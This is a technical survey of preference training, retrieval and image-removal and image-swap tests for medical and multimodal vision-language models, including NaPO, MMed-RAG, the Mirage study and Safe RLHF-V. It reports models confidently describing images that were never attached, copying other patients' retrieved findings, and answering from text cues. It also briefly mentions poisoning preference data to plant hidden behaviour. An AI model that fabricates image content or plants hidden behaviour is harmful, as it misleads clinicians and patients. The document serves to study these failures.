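Few people can label medical scans, and human labels are expensive even for everyday photographs, so developers of multimodal models often generate preference pairs automatically. *DA-DPO* used 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers came from a model with a weakened view of the image or from a language model told to insert errors. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) built a set with 27,400 images and more than 100,000 queries for each of two models.

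Such pairs can contain errors that look random. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) produced rejected answers by hiding the image from the model. Asked about a bear's colour, the model guesses brown. Rejecting that answer is right if the picture shows a polar bear but wrong if it shows a brown one.

Their loss, NaPO, gives less weight to pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the label:

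loss = (1 − pᵠ) / q

Here p is the model's implied probability that the chosen answer is better, and q ranges from near 0, which gives ordinary DPO, to 1. Suppose the model favours the rejected answer by a scaled margin of 4. That pair's weight in training is 0.98 with DPO, 0.13 with q at 0.5 and 0.02 with q at 1. A larger q therefore limits the harm from a false label, but the model also learns little from a correct label that contradicts a confident mistake, which is where correct labels are most useful. Zhang and colleagues adjust q during training, using a larger q when the margin is small.

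VLind-Bench tests whether a model relies on assumptions instead of the image. With LLaVA-v1.5-7B and the same data, replacing DPO with NaPO raised scores on one of its measures from 43.4 to 58.9 and on the other from 32.2 to 44.0. The share of Object HalBench responses with an invented object fell from 29.0% to 25.7%, a difference of about ten responses in 300. But when the only extra data were answers written without the image, DPO scored higher than NaPO on the first VLind-Bench measure, 44.7 to 40.4. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether NaPO can handle errors in AI-generated data more broadly.

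Automatic labelling can also be consistently wrong. *HII-DPO* (2026) uses an object detector, GroundingDINO, to look for each object that an answer mentions, and marks the answer as rejected if the detector fails to find one of them. If the detector often misses small objects, many answers that mention them correctly will be rejected, and the model will learn to leave small objects out. With chest X-rays, this could train a model not to mention small nodules.

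It would be hard to get a reliable value of e by having other AI models check the labels. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini to review 8,386 image preference pairs, and kept a pair if either model approved it. The two models agreed in rejecting 568 pairs, or 6.8%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the number to 1,254, or 15.0%. A rejected pair doesn't necessarily have a flipped label, since the chosen answer may be only slightly better.

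Alqahtani and colleagues had LLaVA rewrite many of the rejected answers, kept the rewrites that another model approved, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the resulting data. They also changed the loss to require a larger margin when the rejected answer contained a more serious error.

| Training | Object HalBench responses with an invented object (%) | AMBER responses with a hallucination (%) | AMBER coverage (%) |
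|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 35.9 | 51.7 |
| Ordinary DPO, original pairs | 37.7 | 25.2 | 49.9 |
| Checked pairs, prompt without examples | 36.0 | 25.5 | 49.6 |
| Checked pairs, prompt with examples | 40.3 | 26.9 | 50.4 |

The stricter check led to more hallucination than no check. The reason isn't clear, because the checked versions differ from ordinary DPO in their data, loss and number of pairs, and each version had only one training run.

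Human labels don't remove the problem if the method never checks them. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses 39,369 pairs to train two copies of a multimodal model, a generator and a critic, to discuss which of two answers people prefer. It treats each human label as correct. A critic that first agrees with the label and then switches to the other answer gets a reward of −2. This discourages bad revisions, but it also penalises the critic for correcting itself when the label is wrong. Pairs on which the two copies fail can also return for another round of training, so mislabelled pairs may come up more often than the rest.

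Attackers can also poison preference data to plant hidden behaviour in a model. *DPOison-VL* (2026) examines this risk for models that take images as input.

Alqahtani and colleagues didn't have people audit their pairs. For medical data, a useful audit would have radiologists relabel a sample with enough pairs for each type of finding, without seeing the original labels. In the invented dataset, 200 randomly chosen pairs would include only about 20 in which the user was mistaken, and an overall error rate of 16% would not show that most of those 20 labels were wrong.

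## MMed-RAG: retrieving reports for medical images

Preference training can also teach a model how to use retrieved documents. In medical imaging, these are usually reports that doctors wrote about other patients' scans. *MMed-RAG* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) combines a search for such reports with preference pairs meant to stop the model from misusing them.

### Searching with a scan

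*MARCH* (2026) describes a system that retrieves reports by finding similar CT scans. It can also predict which of 18 abnormalities a scan shows and look for reports with a similar profile of abnormalities.

MMed-RAG compares the scan directly with the text of the reports. As in text retrieval, two encoders produce the vectors, and the similarity S is the inner product, here of vectors scaled to length one. Training teaches the two encoders to agree. For a batch of scans and their own reports, the loss for scan i is

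−log( exp(S_ii) / Σ_j exp(S_ij) )

This term is lower when scan i is more similar to its own report than to the other reports in the batch. A second term compares each report with all the scans in the same way.

On radiology data, the trained retriever ranked a scan's own report among the first five 71.8% of the time, compared with 23.8% for BiomedCLIP, a general biomedical model. In practice, a new scan has no report yet, so the system retrieves only other patients' reports.

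### Copied findings and overturned answers

The model may therefore copy another patient's findings. To test for this, Xia and colleagues replaced retinal images with noise and kept the questions that LLaVA-Med-1.5 then got wrong. When they added reports retrieved for the original images, the model answered 55.1% of these questions correctly, although the images were still noise. Part of that figure may be chance, because the answers were yes or no and any text that changed a wrong answer made it right.

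Retrieval can also make a model change a correct answer to a wrong one. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in their work on *RULE*, an earlier system from much the same team, found that such changes made up about 47% of errors on two datasets and 58.7% on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays. Plain retrieval lowered accuracy on MIMIC-CXR from 75.8% to 67.4%. If the error share and the accuracy figures come from the same run, retrieval spoiled about 19 correct answers in every 100 questions and fixed only about 11 wrong ones.

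The MMed-RAG paper gives a similar figure of 43.3% for the retina dataset but defines it in two ways. The main text calls it a share of the answers that were originally correct, while an appendix calls it a share of all errors. The appendix's definition is probably right, since it matches RULE's definition and result on the same data.

### One X-ray through the pipeline

In a hypothetical case, the question is whether a patient has a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. The chest X-ray shows a small one on the left.

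1. Recognise the field. A classifier labels the image as radiology, pathology or ophthalmology and passes it to the retriever for that field. It was right 99.83% of the time.
2. Rank the reports. The radiology retriever returns the five most similar ones.
3. Shorten the list. For each report, the system computes log(S_i / S_i+1), which is large when the next report is much less similar. It cuts the list at the first value above a fixed threshold, here 0.2.
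4. Answer the question from the scan and the remaining reports.

| Report | Similarity | Log-ratio to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Small left effusion, pacemaker in place | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Effusions on both sides, enlarged heart | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| No effusion, partial collapse of the left lung | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Rib fractures, lungs clear | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Normal chest | 0.40 | – |

The system keeps three reports. They conflict about the effusion, so the model still has to use the scan. If the task were to write a full report, the model might also mention a pacemaker that this patient doesn't have.

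The system cuts the list of retrieved reports where similarity drops sharply. If the best five reports scored 0.30, 0.29, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.27, it would keep them all, even though none was a good match.

### Three kinds of preference pair

The last component is DPO on pairs built from the model's own behaviour. On their conference poster, Xia and colleagues compare the three problems to copying someone's homework, failing to copy when stuck, and copying homework that is wrong. In the effusion case, where the correct answer is "yes", the pairs would arise like this:

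| Problem | What the model answers | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the image | "Yes" with reports, whether it sees the scan or noise, but "no" with noise alone | "Yes", given the scan | "Yes", given noise |
| Needs the reports | "No" without reports, "yes" with them | "Yes" | "No" |
| Misled by the reports | "Yes" without reports, "no" with them | "Yes" | "No" |

For the first kind, the system picks the least similar image it can find and adds noise until little of the image remains. The model must fail when given only this noisy image, because otherwise it might have guessed "yes" without using the reports. The paper's text includes this condition, but its printed algorithm omits it. The radiology questions produced 1,612 pairs of the first kind, 1,989 of the second and 1,235 of the third.

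The first kind resembles the damaged-image term in mDPO, where unrelated images worked worse than small crops of the original. On yes-or-no questions, this kind also has the side effect of making "no" more likely when it makes "yes" less likely, although the noise supports neither answer.

The printed algorithm also stores the second and third kinds of pairs with only the image and question as the prompt, although in the theory the prompt also includes the reports. If the reports really were missing during training, these pairs would teach the model the correct answer but not when to trust a report.

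### What the theory proves

Xia and colleagues define the weight of the image as

weight = E[ (∂ log π(answer | image, question, reports) / ∂ image)² ]

This weight measures how much a slight change in the image would change the answer probabilities. For a simple linear model, answer = θ₁ × image + θ₂ × question + noise, the weight is θ₁².

The first theorem says that training on the image pairs increases this weight if it starts low enough. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor h. The slope of the new log-probability is then the old slope plus the slope of log h, and the proof bounds how far the two can cancel. If w is the starting weight, an increase is certain when

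w + 2A√w < B

where A and B are larger the more h depends on the image. A model that ignores the image has w = 0, so it meets the condition as long as h depends on the image at all. If h doesn't, A and B are both zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

A second theorem shows that the weight of a helpful report rises if it started low enough, and that the weight of a misleading report falls if it started high enough. Both theorems assume that the model is flexible enough to reach the best possible loss, and the paper doesn't check whether LLaVA-Med meets the starting conditions. The objection that mDPO omits Z seems to apply here too, because the first kind of pair compares answers to different images. Neither theorem guarantees higher accuracy, since a model can become more sensitive to an image and still misread it.

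### What the 43.8% measures

The tests used two datasets of chest X-rays (IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR), one of retina images (Harvard-FairVLMed) and two of pathology slides (Quilt-1M and part of PMC-OA). GPT-4 turned their reports or captions into yes-or-no questions. Xia and colleagues compared MMed-RAG with five ways of choosing output tokens and three other retrieval systems, all on LLaVA-Med-1.5. Beam search, one of the five ways of choosing tokens, tracks several partial answers at once and needs no training or retrieval. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

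| Dataset | LLaVA-Med-1.5 | With beam search | RULE | MMed-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray | 75.5 | 76.9 | 87.8 | 89.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 75.8 | 81.6 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| Harvard-FairVLMed | 63.0 | 80.9 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Quilt-1M | 62.8 | 63.5 | 69.0 | 73.0 |
| PMC-OA | 59.3 | 56.3 | 61.4 | 64.5 |

The paper claims an average relative gain of 43.8% in factual accuracy over the unmodified LLaVA-Med-1.5. This figure averages gains of 18.5% for answering questions and 69.1% for writing reports. Average accuracy on the questions rose from 67.3% to 79.7%, or 12.4 percentage points. That accuracy is 7.9 points higher than with beam search and 1.9 points higher than with RULE.

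The figure for reports comes from BLEU and two similar measures of word overlap, so it doesn't measure factual accuracy. It also doesn't match the paper's results, which give a relative gain of about 94%. RULE's preprint claims 47.4%, and the same arithmetic gives that number from gains of 20.8% on questions and 74.1% on reports. In the conference version, Xia and colleagues claim only the 20.8%.

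The ablations add the components one at a time and score each version by the average of accuracy and two related measures. On IU-Xray questions, retrieval raised this score from 69.0 to 77.1, shortening the list raised it to 79.6, and preference training raised it to 85.8. On the retina images, preference training contributed more than half of the gain, 11.4 of 20.6 points. But the paper includes no version trained on the same questions without reports, so some of the gain from preference training may come from practice with this type of question.

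Each kind of pair helped on its own, and all three together worked best. Xia and colleagues write that the first and third kinds make the best combination of two, but the second and third scored higher in their results, with 83.6 against 83.0 on IU-Xray questions.

After training, the copying rate on the retina images fell from 55.1% to 28.2%, and the share of errors due to overturned answers fell from 43.3% to 8.4%. GPT-4o, without this training, had a copying rate of 12.5%, so a stronger general model may need less correction of this kind. Its share of errors due to overturned answers was 24.8%.

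### How RULE chooses the number of reports

MMed-RAG decides how many reports to keep for each scan. RULE instead picks one number, k, for a whole dataset, using a statistical test:

1. Try each candidate k on n validation questions and record the error rate.
2. Set a maximum acceptable error rate, α, and calculate how likely such a good result would be if the true rate were α. This gives an upper bound on the p-value.
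3. Keep k if the p-value is at most δ divided by the number of candidates, where δ is the accepted chance of a mistake.

Suppose there are ten candidates, 500 questions, a limit of 25% and a δ of 5%. To pass, a candidate then needs a p-value of 0.005 or less. A k with an 18% error rate passes, with a p-value below 0.001. A k with a 22% error rate has a p-value of about 0.18 and fails, even though 22% is below the limit, because 500 questions are too few to rule out chance.

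With probability at least 1 − δ, every k that passes has a true error rate of at most α. This holds only if later patients resemble the validation patients, and patients at a new hospital may not.

RULE's preference training uses only the third kind of pair, where the reports misled the model. On MIMIC-CXR, choosing k raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.5%, barely above the 75.8% without retrieval. Preference training alone raised it to 80.1%, and both together raised it to 83.9%. Xia and colleagues say the gains are smaller on this dataset because its long reports confuse the model.

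### HeteroRAG and a stronger base model

*HeteroRAG* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL in July 2026) builds on both systems. It trains its retrievers on far more data, including 1.1 million radiology images with reports or captions, and adds research papers, Wikipedia, textbooks, guidelines and a database of medical terms as sources. A scan doesn't resemble a page of a guideline, so HeteroRAG has a model write a separate text query for each source. Its preference pairs follow MMed-RAG's but cover documents as well as reports.

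The paper also reran the earlier methods on Lingshu-7B, a newer medical model, using HeteroRAG's retrievers and report collection. The figures are again accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Lingshu-7B | RULE | MMed-RAG | HeteroRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 72.8 | 73.2 | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| SLAKE (radiology) | 83.7 | 84.4 | 86.1 | 87.5 |
| OMVQA-Rad (radiology) | 74.9 | 74.7 | 76.3 | 80.4 |
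| DME-VQA (eye) | 81.9 | 82.6 | 80.7 | 88.6 |
| OMVQA-Oph (eye) | 80.8 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 86.0 |
| PathMMU (pathology) | 57.4 | 65.7 | 68.1 | 75.6 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 77.4 | 82.0 | 85.7 | 90.8 |
| Quilt-VQA (pathology) | 49.3 | 60.4 | 67.4 | 72.9 |

With this base model, MMed-RAG gained at most three points in radiology and lost accuracy on eye images. The large gain on Quilt-VQA should be interpreted with some caution, because Lingshu reached 66.8% on that benchmark without retrieval when Chen and colleagues used DoLa, another way of choosing output tokens.

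Most of HeteroRAG's advantage seems to depend on the documents. On OMVQA-Rad it scored 74.3% with no retrieval, 74.2% with reports alone, 75.1% with documents alone and 80.4% with both. Other patients' reports may help more when the model also has a textbook to interpret them, though a model trained with both might do badly when one is missing.

Better retrieval doesn't stop models from copying the retrieved text. In one of the paper's chest X-ray examples, the radiologist noted low lung volumes and probable partial collapse at the base of both lungs. Without retrieval, Lingshu found nothing acute. HeteroRAG's report was right, but it repeated the retrieved text word for word, including a sentence ruling out heart failure that doesn't appear in the published excerpt of the radiologist's report. Chen and colleagues present this as a success, and the diagnosis did improve, but the example can't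 show whether the model checked the scan.

They also used a larger medical model to sort HeteroRAG's errors on three datasets. On average, it attributed 29% to missing evidence and 63% to failures to combine evidence present in the scan and the text. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) makes the related criticism that systems that just add reports to the prompt don't check retrieved findings against the scan. It reports that retrieval caused more hallucination in chest X-ray reports than the usual failure to read the image did.

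Retrieving less text at a time might help. *AR-RRG* (2026) points out that a whole report covers several parts of the chest, and only some may be relevant to the new patient. It describes systems that retrieve key phrases instead. In the effusion case, such a system could pass on "small left effusion" and leave out the mention of the pacemaker.

### Rare conditions and new hospitals

A rare disease may have no good match among the stored reports. MMed-RAG would still return the closest ones, and its cut-off might keep them all if they were equally poor matches. The reports would then describe more common conditions that look similar, pointing the model towards the wrong diagnosis.

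*MMRareBench* (2026) is a set of 1,756 questions with 7,958 images from published case reports. It is based on the view that doctors facing a rare disease often have to rely on evidence from the case itself. Its results suggest that medical fine-tuning can improve diagnosis but may weaken a model's ability to combine several images. That would be a drawback for rare-disease cases, which often need more than one scan.

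Retrieving reports for a new hospital is a different problem from the one in the MMed-RAG experiments, where the reports came from the training part of the same dataset as the test scans. All of MIMIC-CXR comes from one medical centre in Boston, so the retrieved reports shared the local writing style of the test reports as well as their findings, which probably raised the word-overlap scores.

Xia and colleagues tested MMed-RAG on outside images of retinas and pathology slides, but not on outside X-rays. Accuracy on the pathology questions rose from 59.7% to 62.9%. For the retina reports, BLEU rose from 17.1 to 22.6, but ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, fell from 20.1 to 15.0. OMVQA-Rad is closer to a test on radiology images from elsewhere, since it combines images from several sources and has no training set of its own. MMed-RAG gained 1.4 points on it, and HeteroRAG gained 5.5.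 A hospital could add its own past reports to the collection, but it would need to repeat the tests on its own patients, including some whose diagnoses don't appear in those reports.

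## Tests that remove or swap the image

mDPO and MMed-RAG both raised scores on tests with images. For a hospital, that matters only if a higher score means that the model reads scans better. A model can also get a question about a scan right by guessing from the wording, the answer options or how common a disease is. To find out how often this happens, researchers remove the image, or replace it with a different one, and ask the same question again.

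### Describing images that aren't there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading commercial models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 questions about images without attaching the images. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning that the image was missing or expressing any doubt. The researchers call such an answer a mirage. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

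GPT-5 also judged the answers, checking only whether they expressed doubt or mentioned the missing image. The mirage count therefore includes confident one-word answers as well as detailed false descriptions. An ordinary instruction to base statements on the visual evidence increased the number of mirages, and most models then produced them for 90% to 100% of the questions.

In a clinic, an image upload can fail without anyone noticing. Asadi and colleagues simulated this by telling Gemini 3 Pro that it had one attachment, without providing an image, and asking for a diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

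### Benchmark scores without the images

The researchers then ran four models on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. They define the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

MicroVQA is a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, which is the first percentage divided by the second, is 71%. Across the six benchmarks, each of the four models had an average mirage score between 70% and 80%.

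These scores include lucky guesses. MicroVQA has five options per question, so random answers would get 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies lowers GPT-5.1's mirage score from 71% to 57%. The effect is larger for yes-or-no questions, like those in the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%, even though all its accuracy above chance came from the images.

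The text of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, gives away many of the answers, so guessing doesn't explain everything. Asadi and colleagues showed this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions with the images removed. On the private test questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The comparison with radiologists is uneven, because the model had trained on questions of the same kind and they hadn't.

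GPT-5.1 also did worse when the prompt said the image was missing and told it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, and in 23 of the 30 subjects in one of them, MMMU-Pro. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model in "mirage mode" picks up hidden patterns that it doesn't use when it is told to guess. They acknowledge that they haven't observed this inside the model, and the extra instruction might have lowered accuracy for some other reason. Either way, developers who look for guessable questions by telling a model to guess will miss some of them.

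Training may encourage these habits. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that a model that ignores the image can do almost as well on the usual training loss as one that uses it. Across ten domains, at least one of five commercial models could answer 46% of the questions without the image. The image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain, so an average across domains is a poor guide to any one of them.

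### B-Clean: discarding questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a way to clean existing benchmarks, called B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison without the images.
2. Discard each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the discarded questions and the benchmark's training set, and discard whatever it can answer too.
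4. Compare the models on the remaining questions, with the images.

They tried it without step 3. The arrows show accuracy in per cent before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
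| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, while the other two models swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. They finished about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro.

B-Clean discards many good questions along with the bad. If three models guessed at random among five options, about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³) would be answered correctly by at least one of them. Adding more models to the comparison removes still more questions.

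GPT-5.1 also needed the image for some of the discarded MicroVQA questions. With images, it answered about 641 questions correctly, of which about 37 survived the cleaning and the other 604 were discarded. Without images, it answered only 456 correctly. So for at least 148 of the discarded questions, GPT-5.1 was right with the image and wrong without it. B-Clean dropped these because another model had answered them correctly without the image.

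Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, and they "do not claim that models never use images".

### Questions that clinicians say need the image

Some benchmark questions include a long medical history that makes the diagnosis fairly obvious. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) avoided such questions by choosing 175 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many just ask "What is the diagnosis?" and give five options. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score 20%.

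| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 |

GPT-4o scored so low because it usually refused to answer without the image, which the scoring counts as an error.

The other models seem to have used clues in the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, which is chance level. Its accuracy with the image rose to 90.9%, because the unrelated options were easy to rule out. A model may have memorised the original questions from the web or learned which diagnosis in a familiar set of options is most often correct.

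### Why a good guess doesn't show that the model ignored the image

All these results come from taking the image away, and a serious objection is that they may not show what a model does when it has the image. A model might guess well without an image and still rely on the image when it has one, just as a doctor can often guess a diagnosis from the patient's history but may change their mind after seeing the scan. *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that researchers can't tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image. They can only estimate this by comparing the answer with the one the model gives without the image.

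*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that asks for the capital of Wyoming and comes with a map with the state highlighted. A person could answer it from the text alone, or from only the map and the four cities. A correct answer without the map therefore doesn't show whether a model uses the text or the map when it has both.

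The method classifies questions as redundant (either the image or the text is enough), visual-dominant, textual-dominant or synergistic (only the combination is enough). It first estimates from the question's content how the relevant information is divided between image and text. It then adjusts this estimate using the answers of 14 models given both sources, only one, or just the answer options.

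The final type depends on four estimated chances of a correct answer: p₀ with only the options, p_v with the options and image, p_t with the options and question text, and p_vt with all three. This table applies the formulas to two invented questions.

| Type | Formula | p₀ = 0.25, p_v = 0.80, p_t = 0.90, p_vt = 0.95 | p₀ = 0.25, p_v = 0.30, p_t = 0.35, p_vt = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | min(p_v, p_t) − p₀ | 0.55 | 0.05 |
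| Visual-dominant | p_v − max(p_t, p₀) | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Textual-dominant | p_t − max(p_v, p₀) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Synergistic | p_vt − max(p_v, p_t) | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The highest score decides the type, so one question is redundant and the other synergistic. B-Clean would probably discard the redundant one, which is reasonable when the aim is to test vision but isn't evidence that any model answered without using the image.

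Zhang and colleagues checked their method against human labels for 3,000 questions from three general benchmarks. It chose the right type for 61.3% of the questions, compared with 55.8% for the next-best method and 41.5% for simply comparing the models' accuracy with and without each source. Weak models can distort the method's results. If they read molecular diagrams badly, for example, a question may seem to need both sources when the diagram alone would be enough.

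### Replacing the image with one that changes the answer

Swapping the image avoids the objection to removing it, because the model still has an image. If the new image calls for a different answer and the model's answer changes to match, the model must have used something in the image. Guessing from the text can't explain the change, because the text is the same both times.

Gu and colleagues swapped the images in 40 questions. One question offered carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria as possible diagnoses. GPT-5 correctly chose dermatomyositis with the original image, and made the same choice with no image. Its answers to the substituted pictures suggest that it did use the image when it had one. It chose endocarditis when shown endocarditis and lichen planus when shown lichen planus, and returned to dermatomyositis only when shown porphyria.

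Over all 40 questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% with the original images to 51.7% with the substitutes. Gu and colleagues see this as a sign that models rely on memorised links between images and answers, but GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini must have used the images at least some of the time. A model that ignored the image would give the same answer both times, and that answer could be right for only one of the two images, so its two accuracies could add up to no more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 128%, o3's to 129% and o4-mini's to 109%. GPT-4o's add up to only 78%, which is too low to show whether it used the images.

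Memorised images or harder substitutes could still explain part of the fall. The researchers found the substitutes through Google's image search and accept that the swap may have changed the difficulty.

### The chest X-ray swap test

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger swap test on eight systems with openly available weights: five multimodal models, two language models that received only the question, and a simple classifier that received only the X-ray. Of the 2,548 yes-or-no questions, 1,852 asked whether a particular finding was present.

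Suppose the question is whether an X-ray shows a pleural effusion, and it does. In the same-label swap, the model gets another patient's X-ray that also shows an effusion, so its answer should stay "yes". In the opposite-label swap, the new X-ray shows no effusion, so the answer should change to "no". Lotfinia and colleagues took the questions that each system had answered correctly with the original X-ray and calculated three measures:

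- Unrelated-image answer rate (UAR): the percentage of answers that stay the same after the same-label swap.
- Opposite-label flip rate (OFR): the percentage that change after the opposite-label swap.
- Swap specificity premium (SSP): OFR − (100 − UAR).

The premium is the percentage of answers that change when the label changes minus the percentage that change when it doesn't, which removes changes unrelated to the finding. MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model, changed 53.5% of its answers in the first case and 23.9% in the second, so its premium is 29.6. A model that read every X-ray correctly would score 100. A model that ignores the image would score 0, as would one that changes its answers at random whenever it gets a new X-ray.

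| System | Accuracy (%) | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 40.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| X-ray classifier (1,852 questions) | 72.2 | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

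Three multimodal models and the classifier passed. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, and Mistral's answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. Each system fell into the same group again on X-rays from a second hospital. The researchers used a compressed version of Mistral and a converted version of LLaVA-Med without checking either against the original software, so the results may not hold for other versions of these models.

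The standard for passing is low. When the X-ray was replaced with one that called for the opposite answer, the models that passed still repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong.

Accuracy alone would have been misleading. The text-only MedGemma beat two multimodal models overall. It nearly always answered "yes", so it scored 91.8% on a block of 452 questions where the finding was always present. On 80 such questions, LLaVA-Med scored 100% and three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%. When half the cases had no finding, two of the radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and no system scored above 73%.

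The same study shows that removing the image can give misleading results. Qwen3-VL passed the swap test but kept 64% of its correct answers without any image, so the removal test alone might have suggested that it hardly needed the X-rays. Gemma refused to answer any question about a finding. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat, the three multimodal models that had passed the swap test either declined to answer or answered "no", so their accuracy depended only on how many of the correct answers were "no".

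Lotfinia and colleagues matched the swapped X-rays only on the finding in question, so the patients could differ in other ways that affect a model's answer. For example, a model might detect a collapsed lung from the drain inserted to treat it. To test for this, the researchers blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 18% to 34% of the correct answers from the three multimodal models, compared with 3% to 10% when they covered an equal area in a far corner. The marked region therefore mattered, but most of the correct answers stayed the same without it. Some of the evidence may lie outside the marked regions. Two radiologists reviewed 120 of them, and one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that only 47 did.

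### What this means for claims about hallucination

A method can lower a model's hallucination rate just by making it answer "no" more often. In a hypothetical test, 30 X-rays show a finding and 70 don't. If the model ignores the images and training only makes it less likely to answer "yes", it will wrongly report a finding less often.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 60% | 20% |
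| Invented findings, out of 70 | 42 | 14 |
| Missed findings, out of 30 | 12 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 46% | 62% |
| Swap specificity premium | 0 | 0 |

A paper could truthfully report that the method removed two thirds of the hallucinations and raised accuracy by 16 points, even though the model was no better at reading X-rays and missed twice as many findings. Running the swap test before and after training would reveal this.

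To show that better use of the image reduced hallucination, a developer needs the premium to rise along with the score. It would also help to repeat the comparison Wang and colleagues made for ordinary DPO, and check that a copy of the model trained without images improves less.

To test a system like MMed-RAG, researchers could keep the retrieved reports fixed and swap only the X-ray. The system's accuracy gains would be more convincing if its answers then followed the new X-ray and not the old reports. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that the same kind of test could work for models that write X-ray reports. If a model still described an effusion after researchers swapped in an X-ray of a clear chest, it would be hallucinating, even if its original report had been correct.

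## Safe RLHF-V: safety as a limit on training

A model that reads an image correctly can still give an unsafe answer. Suppose a parent photographs a packet of adult antibiotics and asks how much to give a toddler. The model could work out a dose, which does more of what the parent asked, or it could explain the danger and tell the parent to call a pharmacist, which is safer.

A single preference label can't record both which response is more helpful and which is safer. If half the labellers choose each response, the Bradley-Terry model gives the two equal scores, just as it would if they were equally helpful and equally safe. Each labeller may be right about the quality they had in mind, so this differs from the labelling errors discussed earlier.

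In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) collect separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. They train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then look for the most helpful behaviour that keeps harm below a limit. The method extends Safe RLHF, which was designed for text models.

### Two labels and three levels of severity

Ji and colleagues' dataset, BeaverTails-V, covers 20 kinds of harm, including fraud, cybercrime and dangerous health advice. They found matching images on the web, had a model write eight prompts for each image, and collected pairs of dissimilar responses to about 32,000 prompts.

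Each pair of responses has one label for the more helpful response and another for the safer one. Harmful responses also have a severity level of minor, moderate or severe, and the images have similar levels. For dangerous behaviour, skateboarding in a park is minor, parkour at a dangerous height is moderate, and cliff jumping without safety gear is severe. The paper's title refers to human feedback, but much of the labelling was probably automatic, since the paper cites evidence that GPT-4o labels as well as people do.

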